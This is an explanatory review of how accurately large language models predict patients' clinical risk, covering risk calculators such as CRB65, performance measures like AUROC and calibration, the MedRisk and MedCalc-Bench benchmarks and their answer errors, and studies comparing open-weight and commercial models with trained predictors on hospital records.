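# How accurately large language models predict patients' clinical risk, and how open-weight and commercial models compare

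## What predicting a patient's risk asks of a language model

Clinical risk prediction means estimating how likely a patient is to have a stated outcome within a stated time, such as death within 30 days or a stroke within ten years. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to admit and how aggressively to treat. The estimates usually come from risk calculators (published formulas or points scores) or from trained predictors (statistical or machine-learning models that researchers fit to patient records for one outcome at a time). Large language models ("models" from here on) are trained on text and answer written prompts with text, so a doctor can instead paste in a description of a patient and ask for the risk.

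Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, define a patient's risk as the probability of the outcome among people who share the patient's values on whatever facts the predictor uses. Adding a fact changes the group and therefore the risk. Two patients with identical facts can still fare differently, so a patient's death does not prove that a prediction of 10% was wrong. To see how much the choice of predictor matters, the same researchers trained 59,400 predictors to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour was malignant. They varied the statistical method, how the facts were measured, the hospital that supplied the data and the sample of patients, then applied every predictor to the same 100 women. On average the predictors separated malignant from benign tumours very well. Yet the middle 95% of the estimates for a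 single woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, even when each predictor had learned from 10,000 patients. A model therefore has to be tested on many patients, because nobody can look up one patient's true risk and compare the model's prediction with it.

The tumours in that experiment were already malignant or benign when the women came in, so the task was diagnosis. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, the reporting standard known as TRIPOD, distinguishes diagnosis, which concerns what is present at the moment of prediction, from prognosis, which concerns an event within some period afterwards. Clinical risk prediction as defined above is prognosis. A biopsy can confirm or rule out a diagnosis within days, but checking a prognosis requires waiting to see whether the event occurs. The same performance measures apply to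 both tasks, so examples from diagnosis are still useful.

Exam questions also differ from risk prediction because each has one right option that medical knowledge settles. In *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*, Jin, Wan and colleagues (2024) advise using exam scores only to screen out weak models, since real patients' cases don't come with answer options. In *RiskAgent*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86.0% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but 50.68% and 38.39% on the two halves of MedRisk, a set of four-option questions about patients' risk. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models have replaced it, so these results are better evidence that exam scores can mislead than of what current models can do.

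### One patient, from description to risk

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman sees her family doctor after four days of cough and fever, and the doctor diagnoses pneumonia. She takes a tablet for high blood pressure and lives alone. She is breathing 32 times a minute, her blood pressure is 118/70, and she knows what day it is and where she is. How likely is she to die within 30 days?

A model has to find the relevant facts in that paragraph and weigh them or compute something from them. Then it has to state the result in the required form, which may be a risk group ("intermediate") or a probability ("6%").

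A risk calculator uses a fixed set of facts about the patient and gives each a fixed weight. One of the simplest, CRB65, gives one point for each of four findings. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, recommends using it alongside clinical judgement for adults with pneumonia outside hospital.

| CRB65 item | The patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| New confusion | Knows the day and the place | 0 |
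| 30 or more breaths a minute | 32 | 1 |
| Systolic pressure below 90, or diastolic 60 or below | 118/70 | 0 |
| Aged 65 or over | 72 | 1 |

Her total is 2. A score of 0 means a less than 1% risk of death within 30 days, a score of 1 or 2 means a 1% to 10% risk, and 3 or 4 means more than 10%. She is therefore at intermediate risk, and NICE tells doctors to consider sending patients who score 2 to hospital.

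Even in a sum this small, a model can be right by luck. If it misread her breathing rate as 22, it would score her 1 point instead of 2 and still answer "intermediate", so a tester who checked only the risk group would miss the mistake. If it wrongly judged her to be confused, it would score her 3 and answer "high", which the tester would notice.

A calculator's percentages also depend on the patients and setting they came from. *New perspectives on community-acquired pneumonia in 388 406 patients* reports death rates in German hospitals in 2005 and 2006 by CRB-65 class. The rate was 2.40% for patients with no points, 13.43% for those with 1 or 2 points, and 34.39% for the top class, which also included anyone who needed a ventilator on admission. These figures do not refute NICE's bands, because the patients were all ill enough to be in hospital and the study counted deaths in hospital rather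 than deaths within 30 days. But a model that answered "1% to 10%" for a German inpatient with 2 points would have matched the calculator and still underestimated the risk for patients like that one.

*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) tested these steps separately, using 11 models and 30 invented outpatients. The calculator was SCORE2, a European formula for ten-year cardiovascular risk that is much harder to work out by hand than CRB65. All the models found the traditional risk factors almost perfectly, but their final risk groups agreed only moderately with those of a committee of three cardiologists. The best model, GPT-4o, reached a weighted kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. When the researchers computed SCORE2 outside the model from the facts each model had extracted, for the patients to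 whom SCORE2 applies, agreement rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. With only 30 patients, the ranking of the models is uncertain (the 95% interval for GPT-4o's kappa runs from 0.44 to 0.84), but agreement improved for all 11, which suggests that the weak step is computing the score rather than extracting the facts.

Risk calculators also go by other names. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* lists more than a dozen, including "risk score", "risk index" and "clinical decision rule".

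### The models, and how to ask them

A language model stores what it learns in training as a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The number of parameters often appears in the model's name, so Llama 3.1-8B has eight billion. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion. Larger models usually give better answers but need more expensive hardware.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for anyone to download and run on their own computers. The OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* uses the term in the same sense. Examples are Meta's Llama and the models of the French company Mistral. A commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that its maker or a cloud partner controls, and users send it prompts over the internet. Privacy is one difference for a hospital, since an open-weight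 model can run without patient data leaving the building, though Jin and colleagues note that some commercial services meet American health-privacy rules. They also point out that a local copy gives access to the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. Commercial services often don't provide these probabilities, which matters to anyone testing them.

A medical model is a general model trained further on medical text. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, both built on Llama, appear repeatedly in the literature. A medical model can also be open-weight, since that term refers only to access.

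The simplest approach is zero-shot prompting, where the prompt contains the patient's description and the question but no solved examples, and the model has not been trained on the task. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of solved cases to the prompt.

A language model may give different answers to the same question. It writes its reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time, choosing each from a range of candidates, some likelier than others. A setting called temperature controls how freely it chooses. Near 0, it almost always takes the likeliest token. At higher values it takes less likely ones more often, and may rate the risk of the woman with pneumonia "intermediate" on one run and "high" on the next. Jin and colleagues recommend starting at 0 for reproducibility, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy*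 describes variation between repeats as inherent to these systems, with temperature as one influence on it, and *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 has no meaningful temperature setting. When testers can't reduce the variation, they have to measure it.

### Marking the predictions

A prediction can be counted as correct if it agrees with a risk calculator, as in MedRisk, or with what happened to the patient. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on hospital records and compared their predictions with patients' actual outcomes. The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, because a calculator's answer is itself an estimate and a patient's outcome is partly chance.

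Accuracy is the share of cases that the model answers correctly. It means little without the guessing level, the score expected from random picking. With four options, the guessing level is 25%, so GPT-4o's 38.39% on the numerical half of MedRisk was about 13 percentage points above it.

Accuracy can mislead much more when the outcome is rare. Suppose a hospital follows 1,000 inpatients and 50 of them die. A model that predicts survival for every patient is correct for 950 of them, so its accuracy is 95% even though it identified none of the patients who died. Sensitivity reveals this failure because it measures the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged, which here is 0 out of 50.

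Suppose a second model flags 120 of the 1,000 patients as high risk, and 35 of those die. Its sensitivity is 35 out of 50, or 70%. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who died, is 35 out of 120, or 29%. It wrongly flags 85 patients and misses 15 deaths, so it is right about 900 patients and its accuracy is 90%, five points below the model that never flags anyone. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the further the outcome is from a fifty-fifty split, the easier it is to beat a real predictor on accuracy by giving everyone the same answer.

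Both sensitivity and precision depend on where the tester puts the cut-off between high and low risk. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. Pairing each of the 50 patients who died with each of the 950 who lived gives 47,500 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died. An AUROC of 0.80 means the model ranked 38,000 pairs correctly; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A tie counts as half a correct pair, so the model that predicts survival for every patient scores exactly 0.5, because all its pairs are ties.

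AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) at every possible cut-off. Guessing scores roughly the frequency of the outcome, which is 0.05 among these inpatients. An AUPRC of 0.30 would therefore be six times the guessing level here, but worse than guessing in a group where half the patients die. Researchers often recommend AUPRC for rare outcomes because it does not directly count the many patients the model correctly did not flag. Van Calster and colleagues reject that advice for medicine, where those patients matter too.

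McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that swapping two adjacent patients who are ranked in the wrong order improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves AUPRC more near the top. AUPRC is therefore a reasonable choice when false alarms are a serious problem and only the highest-ranked patients will get attention, but a poor one when missing a patient is the worse error. The rarity of the outcome does not by itself determine which measure to use. The paper also shows that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups of patients in whom the outcome is more common, at the expense of the rest.

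AUROC and AUPRC depend only on how the model ranks patients, so they don't show whether its probabilities are too high or too low. If every probability were divided by 100, a patient at 60% would move to 0.6%, but the ranking and both scores would stay the same. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so among patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in every 100 should have the outcome. A calibration plot makes this comparison across the full range of predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues give a real example in ADNEX, a trained predictor for ovarian cancer. Its AUROC on new patients was 0.91, which is very good, but 23% more women had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

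Many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and both ranking and calibration affect them. Like accuracy, the Brier score can mislead when the outcome is rare. Predicting a 5% risk for all 1,000 inpatients gives a score of 0.0475, which looks excellent even though the predictions don't separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

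The later journal version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists four things as essential to report: AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the stated probabilities for patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit. The list does not include accuracy. Net benefit is the number of correct flags minus the number of false alarms, with false alarms weighted by how much harm each one does. If doctors would accept nine false alarms to catch one death, which means acting at a risk of 10%, each false alarm counts as one ninth of a correct flag. The second model above then scores 35 minus 85/9, or about 26 per 1,000 patients. Flagging everyone scores about minus 56, and the model with 95% accuracy scores zero.

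## Testing a model against risk calculators

Risk calculators are the quickest source of reference answers because they give an immediate result for any patient a tester describes. MedRisk, the four-option test on which GPT-4o did much worse than on exam questions, takes its answers from these calculators. Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, released MedRisk in March 2025 and later revised their paper.

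### How MedRisk turns calculators into questions

The calculators come from MDCalc, a website that doctors use widely. Liu and colleagues collected all the calculators they could get from it and removed those that don't predict the risk of a disease (body mass index and pregnancy due dates, for example), leaving 387. They then had GPT-4o describe a patient for each calculator by picking inputs at random, and used MDCalc's own software to work out the right answer. For a score like CRB65, GPT-4o might pick an age of 80, a breathing rate of 34, normal blood pressure and no confusion, and the software would return 2 points and the matching risk.

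The team did this about 40 times per calculator, asking for a risk group in half of the questions and a number in the other half. That produced more than 15,000 questions. A manual check removed those unrelated to risk, leaving 12,352 questions that covered 154 diseases and 50 specialties. The team then added three wrong options to each right answer, which lets a program mark the replies.

Half of the questions, 6,176, are qualitative, and their answers are risk groups. One is "What is the estimated risk of postoperative pulmonary complications?", and the right answer is "High risk". The other 6,176 are quantitative, and their answers are numerical. One is "What is the Risk Score for Asthma Exacerbation (RSE) for this patient?", and the right answer is "30-37%".

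Liu and colleagues split the questions 7:1:2 into training, validation (tuning a model during training) and test sets. The test set therefore has about 2,470 questions, or roughly six per calculator, which is far too few to judge a model on any single calculator. With some 30 questions per calculator, a split by question puts nearly every calculator in both the training and test sets. A trained model would therefore be tested on new patients but familiar formulas, an advantage a zero-shot model doesn't have.

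On the quantitative half of MedRisk, ten models working without tools scored between 15.83% and 58.77%, while guessing would score 25%. A score well below 25% probably means many replies didn't pick any of the four options in a form the program could read. The models date from 2023 to early 2025. Nobody appears to have published MedRisk results for newer ones as of December 2026, so the range is weak evidence about the models a hospital would consider today.

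Some of those right answers must be lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random from four options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so an accuracy of 58.77% corresponds to a *k* of about 45%. This is a simplification, because real models can often rule out an option or two without knowing the answer. But the best score clearly overstates how often the model could have produced the number without seeing the options.

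### What a correct answer shows

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with LACE, a score for the risk of early death or unplanned readmission after a hospital stay. A 72-year-old man was admitted through the emergency department with worsening heart failure and stayed four days. He gets 4 points for the length of stay, 3 for the emergency admission, 2 for his other illnesses, which score 2 on a separate index, and 2 for his two emergency department visits in the previous five months, for a total of 11.

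To get the risk from that description without relying on luck, a model has to recognise that LACE is the score to use, find the four facts, convert them to points, add them up, and know which risk goes with a total of 11. Some MedRisk questions name the score, as the asthma question does. The question about lung complications leaves the choice to the model, and more than one published score covers that risk. The program marks only the chosen option in both cases, so the result doesn't show which step went wrong or whether two mistakes cancelled out.

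Correct answers are also weak evidence of how the model would do on a ward, because patients with random inputs are not like real patients. Suppose a program tossed a coin for each of the four CRB65 findings. Five patients in 16 would score 3 or 4 and count as high risk, and only one in 16 would score 0. Family doctors don't see pneumonia in those proportions. GPT-4o's picks may have been less even than coin tosses, but they weren't matched to any real group of patients either. Random picking also ignores the links between findings. Very fast breathing and low blood pressure tend to occur together in real patients, so independent draws will produce too many patients with only one of them. A model's accuracy on MedRisk is an average over this artificial mix, and it could be higher or lower on a realistic one.

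The descriptions are probably also easier to read than real ones, because a case written from the calculator's inputs contains everything the calculator needs. A doctor's notes may leave out the breathing rate, or give three different rates from three days.

Even when MDCalc's software applies a formula perfectly, it can give the wrong risk for a particular group of patients, as NICE's bands for CRB65 would have done for the German inpatients with 2 points. Agreement with a calculator measures how well a model reproduces the calculator. A model that reproduces it exactly will predict risk only as accurately as the calculator does for those patients, and MedRisk has no patient outcomes to check that accuracy against.

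### MedCalc-Bench starts from the notes

For *MedCalc-Bench*, Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) started instead with more than 180,000 public patient notes, including anonymised case reports from medical journals, and looked for notes that suited 55 popular MDCalc calculators. GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values each calculator needed, and medical professionals checked and corrected those values. The researchers' code then computed the answers. Only 34 calculators had a suitable note, so for the other 21 the team generated notes from templates or had clinicians write them.

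The resulting test has 1,047 cases. Each has a note, on average about 530 words long, and a question that specifies the value to compute. There are no answer options, so a model will rarely guess the right answer. The model must give the exact score for the 19 calculators that add up points, and come within 5% of the reference answer for most of the 36 that use an equation. In one case, the model must compute the creatinine clearance (a measure of kidney function) of an 87-year-old man. The reference answer is 25.2, so any answer from 24.0 to 26.5 is counted as correct.

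MedCalc-Bench's scoring is stricter than that of MedRisk's qualitative half, where a model can miscount the points and still pick the right risk group. But only 240 of its 1,047 cases, from 12 calculators, concern risk scores. Most of the rest ask for things like cholesterol concentrations, heart-rhythm intervals and due dates. When Khandekar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step without examples, it was right in 71.25% of the cases on physical measurements but only 27.50% of those on risk scores. Its overall accuracy was 37.92%. For judging risk prediction, the accuracy on risk scores is therefore the relevant figure, not the overall accuracy.

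### Errors in the reference answers

Software calculates MedRisk's answers directly from its inputs, so they can be wrong only if the software is wrong. MedCalc-Bench's answers can also be wrong if the note was misread, and GPT-4 did much of the reading.

Ye and colleagues checked the test's original answers with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave it each note and question without the original answer, let it search the web and run code, and told it to abstain if the note lacked the necessary facts. They ran five copies of the model independently on each case and generally kept an answer only if at least four copies agreed. This produced new answers for 887 cases. In 220 of them, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%. In another 66 cases, the copies agreed that the score couldn't be computed from the note. Together, these 286 cases make up 27.3% of the full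 test.

In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin of 17.1 for the patient's albumin, which could not be that high in a living person. The task in another case was to apply a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. Other mistakes were in the code, such as counting part of a coma score twice.

Five copies of one model can all make the same mistake, so three physicians recomputed 50 of the disputed cases, most of them without seeing either answer. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. This suggests that the new answer is usually better when the two conflict. It doesn't mean that only 20% of all the original answers are right, because the researchers deliberately picked cases where the two answers were far apart. The physicians still rejected the new answer in 13 cases, and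 some questions have no single right answer. A note may cover weeks of a patient's care, for example, while the question doesn't specify the day. The right answer can also depend on which guidelines are used, since older American guidance multiplied high doses of the opioid methadone by 12 to express them as morphine, and current guidance multiplies them by 4.7.

In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe (2026) reviewed the code for all 55 calculators and reported more than 20 errors. Because of a misspelt word, one index of coexisting illnesses gave no points for liver disease to patients who had it. A similar mismatch stopped APACHE II, a score for patients in intensive care, from adding its points for chronic ill health. Some items on the list are choices of version rather than plain mistakes, such as replacing an older liver score with its successor. One person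 did the audit, relying heavily on AI models, but anyone can check errors of this kind by reading the code.

Khandekar's team issued corrections in versions 1.1 and 1.2, both released in November 2025. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test cases and annotations. A separate release called MedCalc-Bench Verified, with 1,100 test cases, followed in December. Despite its name, Krohn-Grimberghe found that the APACHE II problem still affected answers in that release.

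The version of MedCalc-Bench used can affect a score more than the choice of model. Ye and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the ability to run code, and it scored 62.6% on the original and 80.5% on version 1.2. Anthropic didn't name the version when it published MedCalc-Bench scores in January 2026, and Ye and colleagues had to rerun the test to work out that Anthropic had probably used the original.

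Errors in the original answers also limit how high a model can score. The original and new answers agree in 601 of the 887 cases with new answers (68%), so a model that always gave the new answer would score about 68% against the originals. In February 2026, four leading models with web search and code scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the originals, at or near that limit. The same replies scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new answers.

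Faulty answers also make worse training data. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B on the same cases, one with the original answers and one with the new ones. Before training, the model scored 28% on the 50 cases that physicians had worked out. Afterward, the copy trained on the original answers scored 38.4%, and the other scored 51.9%. If a model has trained on MedCalc-Bench, part of its score on the original test may therefore come from having learned the benchmark's mistakes.

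### Scores without tools

With one partial exception, the results below come from models that had to rely on what they had learned, because running code or looking up a formula would change what the test measures.

| Model | Version | How the testers asked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | Zero-shot, reasoning step by step | 37.9% |
| GPT-4 | Original | One solved example | 50.9% |
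| DeepSeek-R1 | Original | Zero-shot | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verified | Zero-shot | 34.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | Verified (275 cases) | Zero-shot, code available but not mentioned | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verified | After training on 4,593 similar cases with recomputed answers | 64.2% |

The best zero-shot score Krohn-Grimberghe could find on the Verified version in early 2026 was 34.8%, from a public leaderboard run by Stanford University. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, did about as well in Krohn-Grimberghe's own test, though it may have had some help from code. None of these figures cover the strongest models of late 2026. Given how fast models have improved elsewhere, 35% is a poor estimate of what those models would score.

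Sources report different scores even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 48.1% on the original test in a list that Ye and colleagues compiled, but 34.8% on the leaderboard. The corrections probably don't explain the difference, since they raised Claude's score. Differences in the prompt or in how the testers extracted the final answer are more plausible explanations. The 13-point gap is a reason not to compare scores from different teams.

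These capable models seem to do badly mostly because they don't recall the formulas exactly. When Krohn-Grimberghe pasted each calculator's rules into the prompt, GLM-4.7's accuracy rose from 36.0% to 85.5%. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, an earlier model in the same family, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%, though it had probably been running code without being asked to, which would have inflated the lower figure. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 points of the test's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and only 3 to 5 to reading the notes. These estimates are rough because they come from two mid-range models run through different software. But the pattern fits a 2024 result from Khandekar and colleagues, in which a single solved example, which shows the model the rule, raised GPT-4's accuracy by 13 points. It also fits the cardiovascular study, in which models extracted the facts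 well but had trouble with SCORE2.

A solved example can also help by showing a model how to answer. When Khandekar and colleagues asked the medical model Meditron to reason through problems, it scored 0.38% without an example and 26.27% with one. They attribute its poor zero-shot results to the released version never having been trained to follow instructions. If so, the near-zero score reflects how the model answers more than what it knows.

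### The case for and against calculator tests

Testing against calculators is attractive mainly because it requires no hospital records, no ethics approval, and no waiting to see whether patients recover or die. Testers can therefore cover conditions so rare that one hospital would take decades to collect enough patients. MedRisk includes 387 calculators, and *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) describes a test with more than 700 calculation tasks.

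Calculator tests can also be checked, because every reference answer has a derivation that outsiders can redo. That is how outsiders found the misspelt word and the impossible albumin in MedCalc-Bench. These tests were also still hard for models when many other tests no longer were. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, describes MultiMedQA, an older collection of medical question sets, as mostly saturated because the leading models have mastered the sort of recall it tests.

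Krohn-Grimberghe objects that calculator tests without tools measure another kind of recall. Doctors don't memorise APACHE II, so being unable to recite it isn't incompetence, but copying the wrong laboratory value from a chart is a real mistake. On this view, testers should supply the formula and mark the extracted facts separately from the final answer. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), which tests models with tools, already gives separate marks for choosing the calculator, gathering the evidence and getting the number right. Step-by-step marking can change scores considerably. In an experiment on a cleaned-up MedCalc-Bench, listed in Krohn-Grimberghe's table of published results, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 62.7% to 43.6%.

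The tool-free test is still useful, although the objection is right about what the score means. People do paste a patient's details into a chatbot and ask for the risk, with no calculator attached. If the model reproduces the formula incorrectly, they get a wrong answer, and a test that supplies the formula would not detect this error.

A harder problem is that a calculator test penalises a model for using relevant facts that the calculator leaves out. Suppose the woman with pneumonia also had advanced cancer. CRB65 doesn't include cancer, so she would still score 2 points and the reference answer would still be "intermediate". A model that took the cancer into account and answered "high" might well be closer to the truth, but the program would mark it wrong. This will happen more often as models get better at weighing such facts, so a falling score could be a sign of improvement.

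Public tests can also end up in a model's training data. MedCalc-Bench's notes come largely from published case reports and exam questions, and anyone can download its answers, as well as MedRisk's. A model trained on this material may score well without being able to do the task. Testers can avoid this problem by making a private set of new cases, which are easy to generate from a calculator.

Even when the cases are carefully written, a model's agreement with a risk calculator isn't evidence that it predicts outcomes accurately. The patients in MedRisk are fictional and have no outcomes, so researchers can't use it to measure a model's AUROC or calibration.

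## Testing a model against what happened to patients

The other kind of reference answer is the outcome in the patient's record. For the woman with pneumonia, that means whether she was alive 30 days later. Recorded outcomes are harder to get than a calculator's answers, because the tester needs real records, permission to use them and enough patients who had the outcome.

The tester must also choose a moment of prediction and hide any later information from the model. For example, a model being tested on whether it can predict death using data from the first day in hospital can see that day's blood tests, but not those from the patient's last day. Some of the highest published scores come from tests that don't follow this rule.

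Outcomes depend partly on chance, so no model will get every patient right, and a model's score means little without another score to compare it with. The comparison can be with a trained predictor, an existing calculator such as CRB65, a doctor's own estimate, or the assumption that nothing will change (the patient will survive, or a slow disease such as knee osteoarthritis will stay as it is). The studies below mostly use trained predictors, so they don't show whether a model would beat the doctor who would otherwise make the estimate.

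Assuming no change is hard to beat on accuracy. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (Hou, Fang and Wang, 2026) combined several open-weight models to predict deaths in two sets of hospital records. Predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 80.8% of patients in one set and 94.6% in the other. The combined models were right for 66.4% and 36.4%, respectively, but they flagged about 60% of the patients who died.

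### What ClinicRealm tested

In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) made the broadest of these comparisons, testing 15 large language models, five older text models and 11 conventional predictors. They ran the large language models in April and September 2025. Most of the patient records came from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two anonymised collections from a Boston hospital, available to researchers who sign an agreement. The rest came from 485 COVID-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China early in the pandemic.

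| Outcome | Input | Moment of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | MIMIC-III notes from the first 24 hours | Within 24 hours of admission |
| Death in hospital | MIMIC-IV discharge summary | At discharge |
| Death in hospital | MIMIC-IV or Tongji measurements from the whole stay | At discharge |
| Readmission within 30 days | MIMIC-IV discharge summary, or measurements from the whole stay | At discharge |
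| Remaining days in hospital | Tongji measurements so far | Repeatedly during the stay |

Each test set had 200 patients. The language models mostly worked zero-shot. When one gave no usable answer, the team recorded a probability of 50%. The team first trained the older text models and the conventional predictors on other patients, including 8,750 for the MIMIC tasks. It also trained the conventional predictors on only ten patients, five with the outcome and five without, to test them with very little data.

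### Predicting death from first-day notes

The first task in the table is the most realistic test of predicting death, because the notes were written before the outcome. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, did best with an AUROC of 0.9075. GPT-5 reached 0.8975. GatorTron, the best of the older text models, reached 0.8797 after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

GatorTron had an advantage because its developers had included MIMIC-III notes in its original training text. But it also had a serious handicap, because Zhu and colleagues limited its input to 512 tokens per patient, or roughly 380 words, while the language models could process 8,192. A first day in hospital produces several notes from doctors and nurses, so GatorTron may have missed most of the text the language models received. The result is good evidence that zero-shot models can predict deaths from notes,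 but weaker evidence that they would beat a clinical text model given the same text.

DeepSeek-R1's lead over GatorTron is also small for a test of this size. Only 20 of the 200 patients died, so AUROC is based on 20 × 180 = 3,600 pairs, each matching a patient who died with one who survived. DeepSeek-R1 ranked about 100 more of these pairs correctly than GatorTron did. Each patient who died appears in 180 pairs, so a change in the ranking of one of them could erase the lead.

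### Reading the outcome from a discharge summary

The scores were higher still for discharge summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 0.9789 for death in hospital, and GPT-5 reached 0.976. But doctors write these summaries after the patient has died or left, so the models were classifying something that had already happened, and a doctor could not use the scores to guide treatment. Zhu and colleagues removed words such as "expired" and "deceased", but a summary might still reveal the outcome by describing a decision to stop treatment or by containing no instructions for going home. The researchers call this task document classification and suggest that it resembles automated coding of records.

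A much smaller model did almost as well. In *ClinicRealm*, a preprint that was later updated, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024) report that Gemma-3-4B, with four billion parameters, scored 0.966 on the discharge summaries. On measurements from MIMIC-IV patients, it scored 0.635 at best. This suggests that the summaries make the answer easy to find.

Measurements from the whole stay have the same problem, because a dying patient's last readings are usually very abnormal. On the Tongji data, a conventional predictor called CatBoost scored 0.994 after training on ten patients, which are probably too few for it to learn to predict deaths that well in advance.

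Readmission is different because it happens after discharge. Predicting it from the summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 0.876 and GPT-5 scored 0.863, well above GatorTron's 0.760. But the researchers counted death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission, so a model could score higher by recognising patients who went home to die. Five clinicians also rated the best models' explanations, and they gave those for readmission from summaries the lowest marks for accuracy, averaging 2.80 out of 5.

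The clinicians' sample included 25 randomly chosen patients from each of four tasks. Of the 100 predictions for these patients, 60 were false alarms and one was a missed case. A model can therefore rank patients well by risk and still give the wrong yes-or-no prediction for most of them.

### Predicting from tables of measurements

Fully trained predictors did better than language models when the input was a table of measurements. In predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, AdaCare, a neural network designed for hospital records, scored 0.943 after full training and 0.800 after training on ten patients. GPT-5 scored 0.813, and GPT-4o scored 0.860 when the researchers added example cases to its prompt. In predicting readmission, a fully trained neural network scored 0.825 and GPT-5 scored 0.657.

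The models did worst at predicting how many more days the Tongji patients would stay in hospital. In the preprint, Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-4o was off by 14.6 days on average. The average stay was only 7.1 days, so guessing a week for every patient would almost certainly have been more accurate. A simple neural network trained on the hospital's own patients was off by 2.1 days.

More information didn't always help. When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the measurements along with the discharge summary, its AUROC for readmission fell from 0.863 to 0.738.

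### Studies in which trained predictors win clearly

Brown and colleagues tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 1,500 patients from each of two hospitals. In Boston, the task was to predict which patients would move to intensive care within 24 hours, using data from their arrival in the emergency department, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, it was to predict which inpatients would go home within 24 hours. The trained predictor used gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

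The trees scored 0.894 in Boston and 0.847 at Vanderbilt. GPT-4 scored 0.602 and 0.629, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.517 and 0.537, barely better than guessing. Adding five similar patients and their outcomes to the prompt raised GPT-4's scores by about 0.01.

The trees' probabilities matched the observed frequencies almost perfectly, while those of both language models were far off. On the Vanderbilt task, GPT-4's Brier score was 0.251, about the same as the 0.25 a model would get by giving every patient a 50% probability. In Boston, GPT-3.5 had a much better Brier score than GPT-4 (0.060 against 0.219), even though GPT-3.5 ranked patients worse. GPT-3.5 probably gave nearly everyone a low probability, which produces a good Brier score when the outcome is rare.

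To check fairness, Brown and colleagues also compared error rates, and the share of patients flagged, between groups defined by race, sex and age. GPT-4 had smaller gaps than the trees in all 12 comparisons. This is weak evidence in GPT-4's favor, because its predictions were much closer to coin tosses than the trees' were, and coin tosses would show no gaps on average. Zhu and colleagues also found smaller gaps for leading zero-shot models than for many conventional predictors. Their finding is more encouraging because some of those zero-shot models ranked patients well.

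Newer language models have narrowed the gap with conventional predictors for deaths but still do worse on tables and codes. *GLoC-EHR* (Shin and Kim, 2026) used records from MIMIC-IV, which list diagnoses, drugs and tests as codes, and converted the codes to text for the language models. From the first 24 hours of records, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.827 for death in hospital and 0.639 for a stay of more than seven days. A conventional predictor that counted how often each code appeared scored 0.953 and 0.862. For readmission within 30 days, Llama scored 0.527 and the conventional predictor scored 0.776.

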